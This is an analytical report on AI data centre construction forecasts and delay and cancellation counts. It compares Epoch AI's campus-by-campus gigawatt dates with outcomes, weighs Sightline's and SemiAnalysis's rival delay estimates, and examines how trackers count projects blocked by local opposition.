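### The pause at Fairwater

Plans can also change after the ground has been cleared, as they did at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus. In January 2025 Microsoft paused early work on the second phase to review its scope and "recent changes in technology", according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. Work resumed and then stopped again. Microsoft gave no reason for the second pause, but a spokesperson said the first phase was "fully on track", according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant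 site again*. Microsoft later committed another $4 billion to the site over three years, according to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*.

Satellite images could show that work had stopped, but not whether Microsoft was redesigning the second phase or giving it up. It was redesigning it, and by May 2026 contractors had replaced the original earthworks with new ones for nine buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Each will have about 170 MW of IT power, less than half as much as the site's first building.

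In November 2025, after both pauses, Epoch forecast March 2026 for the first phase of the campus and September 2027 for the whole. Microsoft announced that Fairwater was operational on 16 April 2026, with one building running. If the first-phase forecast referred to that building, it was about a month early. Epoch's current forecast for the whole campus is May 2028, eight months later than its November 2025 forecast, and assumes an average two-year build from the new earthworks.

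### Five gigawatt dates

Epoch published more specific predictions at the same time, naming five campuses that would probably reach 1 GW in 2026 and giving a month for each. This was a fairly easy test of whether physical evidence can predict openings, because all five were well under construction and the first date was only two months away.

The forecasts referred to facility power, while the current entries give IT power. The table below converts between them using a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, Fayetteville and Prometheus, and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building. Fayetteville is the Georgia campus that Microsoft calls Fairwater Atlanta, and its figures come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

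| Campus | Forecast month for 1 GW of facility power | IT power in the relevant entry | Facility power implied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW on 23 March 2026 | 1,092 MW | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW on 15 June 2026 | 1,324 MW | About 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 ("borderline") | 636 MW on 14 June 2026 | 763 MW | Not reached; no further growth projected |
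| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW on 30 November 2026 | 811 MW | Not reached; now projected for July 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW on 1 November 2026 | 1,176 MW | About 4 months late, if the last buildings opened as estimated |

All five campuses were forecast to reach a gigawatt by the end of July 2026, but only two had done so by then, both later than forecast. The shortfall in total capacity was proportionally smaller. Together the five had about 4.2 GW of facility power, compared with the roughly 5 GW Epoch had forecast.

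These misses had different causes. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene were late. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that staff revised Abilene's schedule in April 2026, after Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that only 200 MW was operational. Epoch had believed that twice as many buildings were running, and it moved the date for the last two from July to November. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer but gave no date for the others.

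At Fayetteville the error was mostly one of size. The campus opened all four of its Microsoft buildings three months after the forecast date, and they still fall well short of a gigawatt. Even a peak PUE of 1.4 would bring it only to 890 MW. (The true IT power could be high enough to reach the mark, since the campus would need 833 MW, about 1.3 times the estimate, and Epoch's errors are sometimes that large.)

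Prometheus missed Epoch's forecast partly because Epoch had counted the wrong buildings. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch's staff that five of Meta's data centres there, and one of the fabric-covered halls, weren't part of the AI project. Removing them cut the campus's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. The new date for passing a gigawatt also depends on the PUE. Some of the buildings belong to other operators, and with a PUE of 1.4 the campus would reach that level in January 2027 instead of July.

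Confusing the two measures of power would make the delay look longer than it was. New Carlisle did not reach a gigawatt of IT power until October 2026. Comparing that date with Epoch's January forecast would suggest a nine-month delay, but the actual delay was about two months.

Another problem is that Epoch estimated most of the outcomes of its own forecasts. The evidence is strongest for Colossus 2, where the filing gives power figures, and for the first six buildings at Abilene. New Carlisle's March date depends on how long earlier buildings took.

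Epoch AI did better with another forecast made on the same day, that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. On 30 November, Epoch AI ranked it first, with 1.475 million. A forecast for a whole year can still be right after a four-month delay, unlike a forecast for a single month. This method may therefore work well for predicting the size of the largest data centre at the end of a year, even when most of its dates are wrong, although one success is limited evidence.

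### Revisions to the past

In a list of future openings from about June 2026, Epoch AI expected two more buildings to open at New Carlisle on 21 June. A later entry gives the date as 19 October. The expected openings of the fourth and fifth buildings at Omaha have each been delayed by a year, to January and July 2028, and in May the land for them was still empty. Prometheus was to have a million H100-equivalents by October 2026, but Epoch now expects it to get close to that in July 2027. Colossus 2, however, opened its next phase two weeks early. These are only some of the sites on the list, but most of the date changes among them are delays.

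The June list gave Prometheus 760,000 H100-equivalents on 28 May 2026 and labelled this an observed record. The October entry gives it 419,000 for the same date. On the revised figures, New Carlisle held the record, with 686,000. Epoch's estimate that the record doubles every seven months comes from the same series, so new infrared footage of a building can change even the historical trend that forecasters extrapolate.

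Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* is an automatic log of changes, with 404 items by 6 November 2026. It lists new sites and major changes in power, computing capacity, cost and chip counts. A delay that leaves a project's final size unchanged might not appear in it, so forecasters who want to score Epoch's dates should save their own copies of them.

### SynMax's estimate for 2026

SynMax has used satellite monitoring to assess a much wider group of projects, comparing the visible progress at each site with its planned opening date. In 2026 the Financial Times published SynMax's finding that about 40% of US data centre projects due that year risked delays of more than three months. Companies denied that their projects were behind.

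Such a denial is hard to assess without knowing which phase and which date the company means. Microsoft's statement that its Wisconsin site was "fully on track" was about the first phase, and the company made it while work on later phases had stopped. SynMax sells monitoring to people who worry about delays. Its estimate is a forecast of lateness made during the year, so it can't serve as a delivery rate. The estimate also counts projects rather than capacity, so if the late projects are larger than average, more than 40% of the capacity is at risk.

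SynMax had earlier found that the median build had become five months faster. That finding and the estimate can both be true if developers now promise dates that even a faster build can't meet. The calculations in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027* also exclude extreme delays and unusually fast builds, so the median doesn't reflect the worst cases.

For an ordinary American project already under construction, a 40% chance of opening more than three months late is a reasonable starting point. The rate was higher among Epoch's five gigawatt campuses, four of which missed their dates by at least three months. But those five were among the largest and most hurried projects in the country, and Epoch had set the dates itself.

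## Surveys of projects due in a given year

SynMax's 40% is a forecast, whereas Sightline Climate counted how many of the projects due in 2025 had missed their dates. Sightline also made a forecast for 2026, and by April several news outlets were reporting that forecast as if developers had already delayed or cancelled half of America's new data centres.

### The 2025 count

Of the 110 projects due to open in 2025, 26% ran late and another 10% quietly moved their opening dates back, according to Sightline's February 2026 report, quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026).

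Sightline's own publications are inconsistent about whether the 26% is a share of projects or of capacity. The quoted passage refers to projects, but Wang (2026), who also co-wrote the full report, writes in the firm's web summary, *Data center outlook*, that 26% of expected capacity slipped. Sightline Climate repeated the capacity version in a March press release.

The 26% figure is better read as a share of projects than as a share of capacity. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Wang, gives it as 26% of 110 projects. Axios, Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) and Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) also treat it as a share of projects. The summary then refers to "another 10% of projects", which makes little sense after a share of capacity. On this reading, about 29 projects ran late and 11 more moved their dates. The late projects'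 share of capacity could also be 26%, but nobody has shown that it was.

The share of projects that run late can be very different from the share of capacity that runs late. Wang reports that sites with their own power plants, including those that also use the grid, make up less than 10% of projects but nearly half of announced capacity. If all of those sites ran late and no others did, the delay rate would be under 10% by projects and nearly 50% by capacity.

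A project that moves its date back is late, so the full delay rate for 2025 is nearer 36% than 26%. Neither figure shows how long the delays were. Hiar describes the 26% as data centres not completed during the year, which suggests that Sightline counted a project as on time if it opened by the end of December. A project that slipped from December to January would then count as late, but one that slipped from February to November would not.

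With 110 independent projects, the margin of error on a 26% rate would be about plus or minus eight percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because projects share causes of delay. Six of the late projects were in Texas. The developer QTS had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of it was still under construction despite a promise to open by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media. Sightline could track this because QTS posts each project's status on its website. Amazon, Meta and the Stargate partners don't share their timelines, so their delays are harder to detect. The rate therefore probably overrepresents companies that commit to dates in public.

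It also leaves out older plans. If the 110 projects came from Sightline's usual list, which starts in 2024, each had less than two years between its announcement and its promised opening. Some were presumably well under way when the developer announced them, which would lower the rate of delay, while others may have had dates that no developer could meet, which would raise it. Sightline doesn't report how many projects were of each kind.

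### The forecast for 2026

Sightline counted roughly 140 projects due worldwide in 2026, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW. In February, about 5 GW of that was under construction, and about 11 GW had no visible construction. The firm forecast that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW would not be delivered in 2026.

This range is a judgement based on the previous year's record, with an allowance for worse conditions. Wang writes only that it "wouldn't be surprising" given that record. She told Latitude Media that developers had probably planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment, and that those due in 2026 would have a harder time. Developers hadn't disclosed how they would get power for a quarter of the 2026 projects.

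Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with its own construction figures. If 30 to 50% of the capacity is delayed, between 8 and 11.2 GW opens on time. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to go from no visible work to full operation in about ten months, which is faster than the typical build time Sightline reports. If everything without visible construction failed to open that year, 69% of the capacity would be delayed. Either the forecast was too optimistic or the 5 GW figure was too low.

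The forecast was also compatible with a record year in 2026. Nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, itself a record, and Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat it. Even if half of the planned capacity slipped, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the 2025 total by a third.

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), published in July, reports a "recent market outlook" from Currence. This is Sightline's new name since June, as its founders explain in Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!* The outlook has the same figures as Sightline's February forecast, with 777 projects, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. Five months of building must have changed at least the amount under construction, so the article is repeating the February forecast. It gives no count of what had opened since then.

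Figures for the whole market can't fill that gap because they don't show which projects opened on time. The property firm CBRE put capacity in its primary markets at 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*), but that total includes both old and new capacity. To score Sightline's forecast, someone would have to add up how much of the 16 GW from the 140 projects on the February list was running on 31 December. A total between 8 and 11.2 GW would match the forecast. Capacity from projects that weren't on the list shouldn't count.

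Other firms have published similar numbers. In June, the investment bank Jefferies found that builders had started on only half of the US capacity due in 2026 (ServerNews, *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*, 2026). Most of the other half would have to be late, since only half a year remained. Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise* reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that 35 to 40% of announced capacity worldwide is "at risk of delay or cancellation". This estimate can't be scored, because it has no deadline and a project at risk may still open on time.

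### From "delayed" to "cancelled"

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about how much the American build-out depends on Chinese electrical equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues say Bloomberg didn't lead with the delays, and they blame TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and The Register for publishing sharper versions within days, in which half of the data centres were cancelled.

This account understates Sightline's responsibility. Its own web summary in February had the headline "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize", although the text below forecast delays. On the same day, Hiar wrote that about a third of the year's data centres would be late "or may never be built at all". He had some reason to mention the second possibility, since Wang had told him that a delay is often the clearest public sign of a dead project.

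The idea had appeared even earlier, in January, when *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) drew on a study by the Uptime Institute, a data centre standards body. The text gave projects not being built as one of two possible outcomes, but the headline mentioned only that one.

After Bloomberg's article, reports narrowed the forecast from the world to the US and added cancellations. webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) said that 30 to 50% of large US data centres would be "delayed or canceled", as did Sims (2026) in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) gave only the upper figure in its headline, though its text was about facilities opening late. Some later articles were more careful, such as Denning's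 *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (2026), which said that perhaps half of the projects wouldn't arrive on time. But around August, AlgeriaTech (2026) was still giving the April version.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Area | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Wang | World | 30–50% of capacity late |
| 24 February | Hiar | Not stated | 30–50% of projects late, some perhaps never built |
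| 8 April | webhosting.today | US | 30–50% delayed or cancelled |
| 23 April | KSST Radio | US | Half delayed or cancelled (headline) |
| 22 June | Denning | Not stated | Perhaps half late |
| About August | AlgeriaTech | US | 30–50% delayed or cancelled |

Some reports also confused the capacity figures. The 16 GW total is worldwide, and about 12 GW of it is in the US, but webhosting.today merged the two figures into "12 to 16 GW of US capacity". That article and Sims also put 16 GW at the announced stage, where Sightline had 11 GW. Adding the 5 GW under construction would make 21 GW, which is more than the 16 GW total.

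Sources report the 5 GW under construction as both a world and a US figure. Latitude Media says most of it is in the United States. If all of it were there, builders would have started on 42% of the US capacity due in 2026 and none of the 4 GW due elsewhere, which is hard to believe. By Sightline's count, the US figure was probably somewhat below 5 GW.

Changing "delayed" to "cancelled" is worse for a forecast of total capacity than any of these slips. If half of the 16 GW opens six months late, the total at the end of 2027 doesn't change. If developers cancel that half, the total stays 8 GW lower unless they build the same capacity elsewhere.

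### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June Knuhtsen and colleagues replied for SemiAnalysis. They accept that many projects are late and name several whose delays they caught early, but they object to the list of projects behind the percentage. They think it tracks large public announcements and therefore leans towards speculative campuses by developers with little experience. Almost all the projects that Sightline flags are at the announced stage, and SemiAnalysis's model puts such projects in 2028 or later, so they argue that these projects were never 2026 capacity and can't be counted as late for that year.

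The part about inexperience is well supported. Wang herself says that delays are worst among smaller and newer developers. Aurora Energy Research, an energy analysis firm, estimates that newcomers account for about half of the capacity planned in the United States (145 of 277 GW), according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem* (2026). Aurora counted only projects with a site, permits or an active request for a grid connection. Because this excludes the weakest projects, newcomers could easily make up a larger share of a list of announcements.

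The reply's criticism of Sightline's method is less fair. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the "half" claim to forecasts that people made with AI coding tools and that take announcements at face value. They give no evidence that Sightline worked this way. Sightline did discount the announcements, though crudely. It separated capacity under construction from capacity that was only announced, and it forecast that much of the total would not open on time.

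Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that Sightline's 5 GW is several times too low. From satellite images, they find that the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than that under construction on their own sites. However, Sightline's figure covers only capacity due in 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't say whether they left out buildings due later, which could be under construction now without contradicting Sightline.

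Bisnow's *Data center vacancy at record low as supply pipeline slows* reports that CBRE counted 5,994 MW under construction in eight North American hubs at the end of 2025. Those hubs don't include Abilene or Memphis, so the total for the continent must have been well above 5 GW. CBRE's count, too, isn't limited to projects due in 2026, but it's still plausible that Sightline's figure of 5 GW under way is an undercount. That would also explain how Sightline could expect at least 8 GW to open.

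SemiAnalysis's last piece of evidence is the stability of its own forecast. Over six months, its estimate for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for hyperscalers' own North American sites and by less than 5% for colocation, where a developer rents space to other companies. SemiAnalysis argues that these numbers would have moved much more if half of the real projects had been slipping.

A stable forecast can still be wrong, and nobody can check this one until the year is over. Small revisions to a year-end total can also hide larger revisions to new capacity. Suppose that 20 GW was already running at the start of the year and SemiAnalysis expected another 10 GW. A 1% cut to the total of 30 GW would remove 0.3 GW, or 3% of the new capacity, and a 5% cut would remove 15% of it. The published figures are also net changes, so a delay at one site could cancel out an early opening at another. (The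 post also counts it as a success that SemiAnalysis predicted 1.7 GW of active power for CoreWeave at the end of 2026, but this matches CoreWeave's own guidance for a date that was still six months off.)

More importantly, the two firms measure different shortfalls. Sightline compares what opens with what developers promised, while SemiAnalysis compares its latest forecast with an earlier forecast that had already discounted the promises. Suppose developers promise 16 GW, SemiAnalysis expects 9 GW and 9 GW opens. Developers have fallen 44% short, but SemiAnalysis's forecast was correct. Someone starting from a list of announcements needs to apply the 44% discount, but applying it to SemiAnalysis's forecast would discount the same projects twice.

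SemiAnalysis promotes its paid model throughout the reply but doesn't publish the model's site-by-site figures, and it says that it keeps some of its methods private. Sightline offers a public version of its report, but only clients get the full dataset. Outsiders therefore can't settle the argument by comparing the two lists project by project.

The choice of project list can greatly change a delay rate, even when everyone agrees on what opened. For 2027, Sims gives Sightline's total as more than 25 GW. IIR Energy, another tracker, has about 37 GW, while SynMax expects completions only in the low 20s, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026). If 22 GW opened, the shortfall would be 12% against 25 GW and 41% against 37 GW. The two lists may differ slightly in the area or project sizes they cover, which the percentages alone would not show.

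### Two campuses, counted four ways

Cloudburst has moved the 50 MW first phase of its 1.2 GW campus from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the new date is still too early, because Cloudburst broke ground in November 2025 and got the county's approval in April 2026 but hadn't started on the building's shell by June. The outlook for Data City, with 300 MW of its 5 GW due in 2026, looks much worse. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news since the announcement, no sign of work in satellite images, and a company website with little on it except a contact button.

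This example assumes that both campuses miss 2026 and that ten ordinary projects of 200 MW each open on time. The ten projects are invented so that the late campuses' share of the whole list can be calculated.

| What the tracker counts | Due in 2026 | Late | Delay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Capacity of the phases due | 2,350 MW | 350 MW | 15% |
| Full capacity of every campus | 8,200 MW | 6,200 MW | 76% |
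| Capacity of the phases due, without Data City | 2,050 MW | 50 MW | 2% |

In every row, the same ten data centres open and the same two don't. The third row is an error, because nobody promised 6.2 GW for 2026. The last row follows SemiAnalysis's approach of leaving out a project that was never credible. This is reasonable if the forecaster excludes the project before its due date, but excluding it afterwards because it failed would make any list look reliable.

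Knuhtsen and colleagues don't name the public estimates that counted all of Cloudburst in 2026. Sightline probably didn't often make the mistake of counting a project's full capacity in one year. Its 2026 projects average about 114 MW, less than half the average for its full list, as one would expect if it counted mainly the phases due that year. Data City at full size would have made up nearly a third of the 16 GW.

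### Projects too young to have an outcome

A count by GlobalData, a research company with its own database of construction projects, looks worse than any of Sightline's figures. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 (90%) hadn't reached the execution stage by June 2026. GlobalData rated 31 of the 526 as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as medium likelihood and 108 as low.

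In June 2026 the projects were between five and 17 months old, and MEED itself estimates that an AI data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. With preconstruction as slow as BloombergNEF found, most of the 583 would still have been waiting to start even if all of them were going to succeed, so these figures do not show a 90% failure rate.

Statisticians call such projects censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome. They provide little evidence about the eventual success rate, as a simple calculation shows. If all of the projects were 11 months old, and 70% would eventually start construction at times spread evenly between six and 42 months after announcement, about 10% would have started by now. The share would also be 10% if only 30% would ever start, at times spread evenly over the first 33 months. GlobalData's count fits both cases equally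 well, although the success rate in the first is more than twice that in the second.

Older projects are more informative, but only if the total number announced is known. MEED reports that 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 hadn't begun construction, without giving the total announced in either year. The 149 projects still waiting after about three years would be half of the 2023 total if that total was 300, which would be a bad sign, but only 15% if it was 1,000. The 387 is also MEED's count of medium-likelihood projects from 2025, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

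With those totals, GlobalData could make a sound estimate from unfinished projects. The usual method calculates what share of the projects still waiting at each age start before the next age. If 10% start in their first year, and 30% of those still waiting start in their second, then 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% are still waiting after two years. The 2025 projects would help to estimate the first-year share, and the 2023 projects would help to estimate all the later shares. Cancelled projects need their own category, because dropping them would assume that they were as likely to be built as the projects that survived.

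GlobalData's likelihood ratings don't solve the problem, because they are forecasts too. They would become useful if GlobalData published how many of the projects it rated "high" in earlier years actually started.

Sightline avoids part of this difficulty by grouping projects by due date instead of announcement date. All 110 of its 2025 projects were supposed to have opened, so it could calculate how many were late, but not yet how many of the late ones would ever open. It had recorded nine cancellations by February, but dividing them by the 777 projects wouldn't give a cancellation rate, because most of those projects weren't due yet.

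### What both firms could accept

Sightline and SemiAnalysis agree more than the tone of the reply suggests. Both expect more new capacity in 2026 than in 2025, and both find that developers who secured power and equipment early are mostly getting their data centres built. They find that the problems are concentrated in projects that have little in place beyond an announcement. Neither has evidence that developers have cancelled half of the capacity due in 2026.

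They might even agree with a claim from Zou and Taylor that sounds more extreme, that roughly half of all announced US capacity "will never get built". Zou and Taylor were launching a product for telling real projects from doubtful ones, so they had a commercial interest in the claim, and they don't show how they got the figure. But the claim covers every announced project, whatever its due date, and SemiAnalysis also regards most early-stage capacity as speculative. Half of all announced capacity could fail even if nearly all of the capacity under construction for 2026 opens within a few months of its planned date.

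The two firms still disagree about how much of the 2026 capacity was under construction, and about whether weak projects belong in that year's total. A forecaster working from public announcements has to include weak projects, because they are on the list. For large projects due within the year, Sightline's 2025 count supports a starting estimate that 26 to 36% will be late. A project due in less than 12 months with no visible construction is far more likely to be late, and both firms would predict that.

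## Counts of cancelled and blocked projects

Sightline's worldwide database listed only nine cancelled projects in February 2026, according to Axios. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the United States alone in the three months to March. Its count is so much higher mainly because it uses this broader definition.

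### Who counts, and what

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security company. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years of American projects that had run into permitting or regulatory trouble, mostly because of organised activists. For 2025, Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). The first quarter of 2026 had more projects than all of 2025, but their total value was lower. The count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

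Data Center Watch also counts opposition groups. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, but TechSpot gives only 843 for the following quarter. A doubling followed by almost no growth suggests that some of the jump came from finding groups that already existed. In any case, a forecaster can't convert the number of groups into a chance of cancellation.

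A widely reported count from November 2026 comes from Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Johnson gives the total since 2024 as "$271 million", which must be a slip for billion. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, adds that the 16 projects were worth $64 billion, a figure unrelated to the $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first report. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 16 to seven about one time in ten.

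Relae's earlier count was broader. Carbon Direct (2026) found 46 projects that developers or authorities had publicly delayed or cancelled after opposition between January 2024 and May 2026. Data Center Watch found 75 in a single quarter using a similar description, so the two must differ greatly in how thoroughly they search or in what they count as a delay.

The climate news outlet Heatmap runs a paid tracking service that surveys officials, filings and local media. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. About $130 billion of its total falls in the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for that quarter.

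| Counter | What it counts | Period | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, in Axios | Cancelled, worldwide | Database in February 2026 | 9 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed, US | Q1 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed, US | Q2 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Carbon Direct | Delayed or cancelled, US | January 2024 to May 2026 | 46 | $170 billion |
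| Relae, in McLaren | Stopped, US | Q3 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled, US | January to September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion |

Some lists count places instead of projects. *AI Rejected* (Bryce, 2026) lists American communities that have rejected or restricted data centres, so a county that bans them can add to the total even if nobody wanted to build one there.

Data Center Watch and Heatmap sell detailed data on these disputes, and Relae advises developers on how to avoid them, so all three have a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

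### Blocked or only delayed

Data Center Watch's first report separated blocked projects from delayed ones, but its public summary for early 2026 doesn't. Exponent (2025) quotes the first report's split as $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed, so blocked projects made up about 28% of the total.

Heatmap's count allows a rough estimate of how many of the projects blocked or delayed in 2026 were cancelled. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap found two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Fortune gives the same figures for 2024 and 2025 and adds more than 20 for the first quarter of 2026. If all of those 2026 cancellations are among Data Center Watch's 75 projects, about 27% of the 75 were cancelled. This is close to the earlier 28%, although that figure is a share of dollars, not projects.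 A forecaster who has only a "blocked or delayed" total could reasonably treat a quarter to a third of it as cancelled.

A project counted as blocked may still be built. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. In Brighton, Colorado, the companies behind an eight-building campus withdrew their application without saying why. *Another One Bites The Dust*, from the advocacy newsletter The Brockovich Report, counts this among the projects that "fall by the wayside", but notes that the applicant or anyone else can apply for the site again. A tracker should record Brighton as withdrawn and check the site again a year later.

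### Why the totals are not rates

A cancellation rate needs a count of all the projects that could have been cancelled, but most published shares use a narrower group. The Independent's *Big Tech's fast-expanding plans for data centers* reports that Data Center Watch found 20 proposals blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. These were two-thirds of the proposals it was tracking, so it was tracking about 30. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) reports that the United States had 770 planned data centres in January 2026, of which 99 faced opposition. The two-thirds therefore can't be a share of all planned projects, and is probably a share of projects already in some trouble.

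Heatmap reported in January that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition were cancelled, and by October its figure for 2026 was about half. The share is much lower when measured in dollars. Heatmap says roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces opposition. The $260 billion cancelled is 26% of that if the trillion includes it, or 21% of the combined total if it doesn't. Large projects may survive opposition more often, or many of the disputes may be too recent to have ended.

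Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap, and disclosure is less common at the early stage, when projects most often fail. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* includes only disclosed values in its $156 billion. These gaps make dollar totals too low, but the disclosed values are what developers hoped to spend, which tends to inflate them. A single project can also dominate a total. Rogelberg mentions a $100 billion project in Utah, whose cancellation would have added more to a quarterly total than all 16 of Relae's projects together.

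A project's announced dollar value may or may not include the servers, so it is a poor guide to capacity. At Epoch AI's typical costs, Relae's $64 billion would pay for 1.7 GW if it includes servers and networking, or 5.3 GW if it covers only land, buildings and utility works. Heatmap's count for 2025 is more useful here because it reports capacity directly, with at least 4.7 GW across the 25 cancelled projects, or an average of about 190 MW each.

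### Calculating a cancellation rate

The simplest true rate follows one cohort:

Cancellation rate by date T = capacity announced in a period and finally withdrawn or refused by T ÷ all capacity announced in that period

Estimating cancellation rates for young cohorts requires the same age-by-age method used for construction starts among GlobalData's unfinished projects. Suppose 5% of projects are cancelled and 5% open in their first year, and 10% of the remaining 90% are cancelled in their second. After two years, 5% + (90% × 10%) = 14% have been cancelled. If 100 projects were announced in each of two years, dividing the 19 cancellations by the 200 projects would give 9.5%, because half the projects have had only one year to be cancelled.

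No public source breaks down cancellations by project age, but Heatmap's figures allow a rough estimate. Of the 770 projects in planning as of January 2026, more than 20, or about 2.6%, were cancelled in the following quarter. At that pace, about 10% would be cancelled in a year. In 2025, 25 projects were cancelled and 770 remained, a cancellation rate of 3% for the year.

These rates cover only cancellations that followed local opposition, so the rate for all causes must be higher. New projects announced during the quarter would lower the 2.6% figure, and unreported withdrawals would raise it. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had found only four cancellations in 2026 by February, which shows how much the count depends on how thorough the search is. For an American project still in planning, 10% a year is a reasonable starting estimate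 for cancellation through opposition, but it is too high for a project already under construction.

### Why projects are cancelled

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 cancelled projects that Relae counted. According to McLaren, they formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. But Relae looked only for projects that opposition had stopped. Its count would leave out a project that faced no local opposition but whose developer ran out of money, so these figures don't measure how common each cause of cancellation is overall.

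*Refused zoning.* Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reports that the city council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a rezoning for a 200 MW data centre beside a power station in February 2026. Cloudburst's much larger campus in the same area got its county's approval two months later, so one authority's refusal is weak evidence of how another will decide. Zoning can also end a project indirectly. The developer Natelli withdrew a 250 MW proposal in Wake County, North Carolina, and blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also been protesting, so a tracker that allows only one cause per project could list this one under either zoning or local opposition.

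Prince William County, Virginia, changed its zoning to allow a multibillion-dollar development by Compass and QTS. Nearby residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued. A court invalidated the changes, the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in March 2026, and both developers gave up, according to the Warrington College of Business. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the project. A project with local approval can therefore still be blocked while a lawsuit is pending. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that some developers are now suing over local resistance and have begun to win.

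The loss of a tenant or financing is the hardest cause to document, because a developer without a customer has no reason to announce that it has stopped. A year after APR Energy announced its Texas campus without a tenant, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no further news of it, so the project may have been abandoned. OpenAI's decision to pull out of an expansion at Abilene is a clearer case of a lost tenant, but it didn't amount to a cancellation, since a developer can offer the space to someone else.

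Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that would run on its own gas turbines. State officials found that the turbines could emit about twice the nitrogen oxides that the application allowed for. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. A count of cancellations would not include this long delay.

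### Do only early proposals die?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that nearly all cancelled projects were only proposals, with no equipment ordered, no grid agreement and no capacity due in 2026. They say opposition often blocks a speculative rezoning but rarely stops a well-funded project already under way.

Relae's figures mostly support them. At least 11 of its 16 projects were stopped by a denial or a zoning ban, which usually comes before anyone can build. Heatmap also says that proposals most often fail early. But neither Relae nor Heatmap gives the stage of each cancelled project, and SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its own breakdown.

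The harder cases are projects that failed before construction but after their developers had spent a lot. Knuhtsen and colleagues count Compass's withdrawal in Virginia as a paper proposal, although Compass had won its rezoning before the courts overturned it. Amazon got further in Ashburn, Virginia. It paid $427 million in 2026 for a 122-acre university campus because the zoning seemed to allow data centres, and in July it filed plans for four buildings. In October it agreed never to build data centres there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post. The case shows that a rich developer will abandon an expensive site, but it doesn't refute the argument, since construction hadn't begun.

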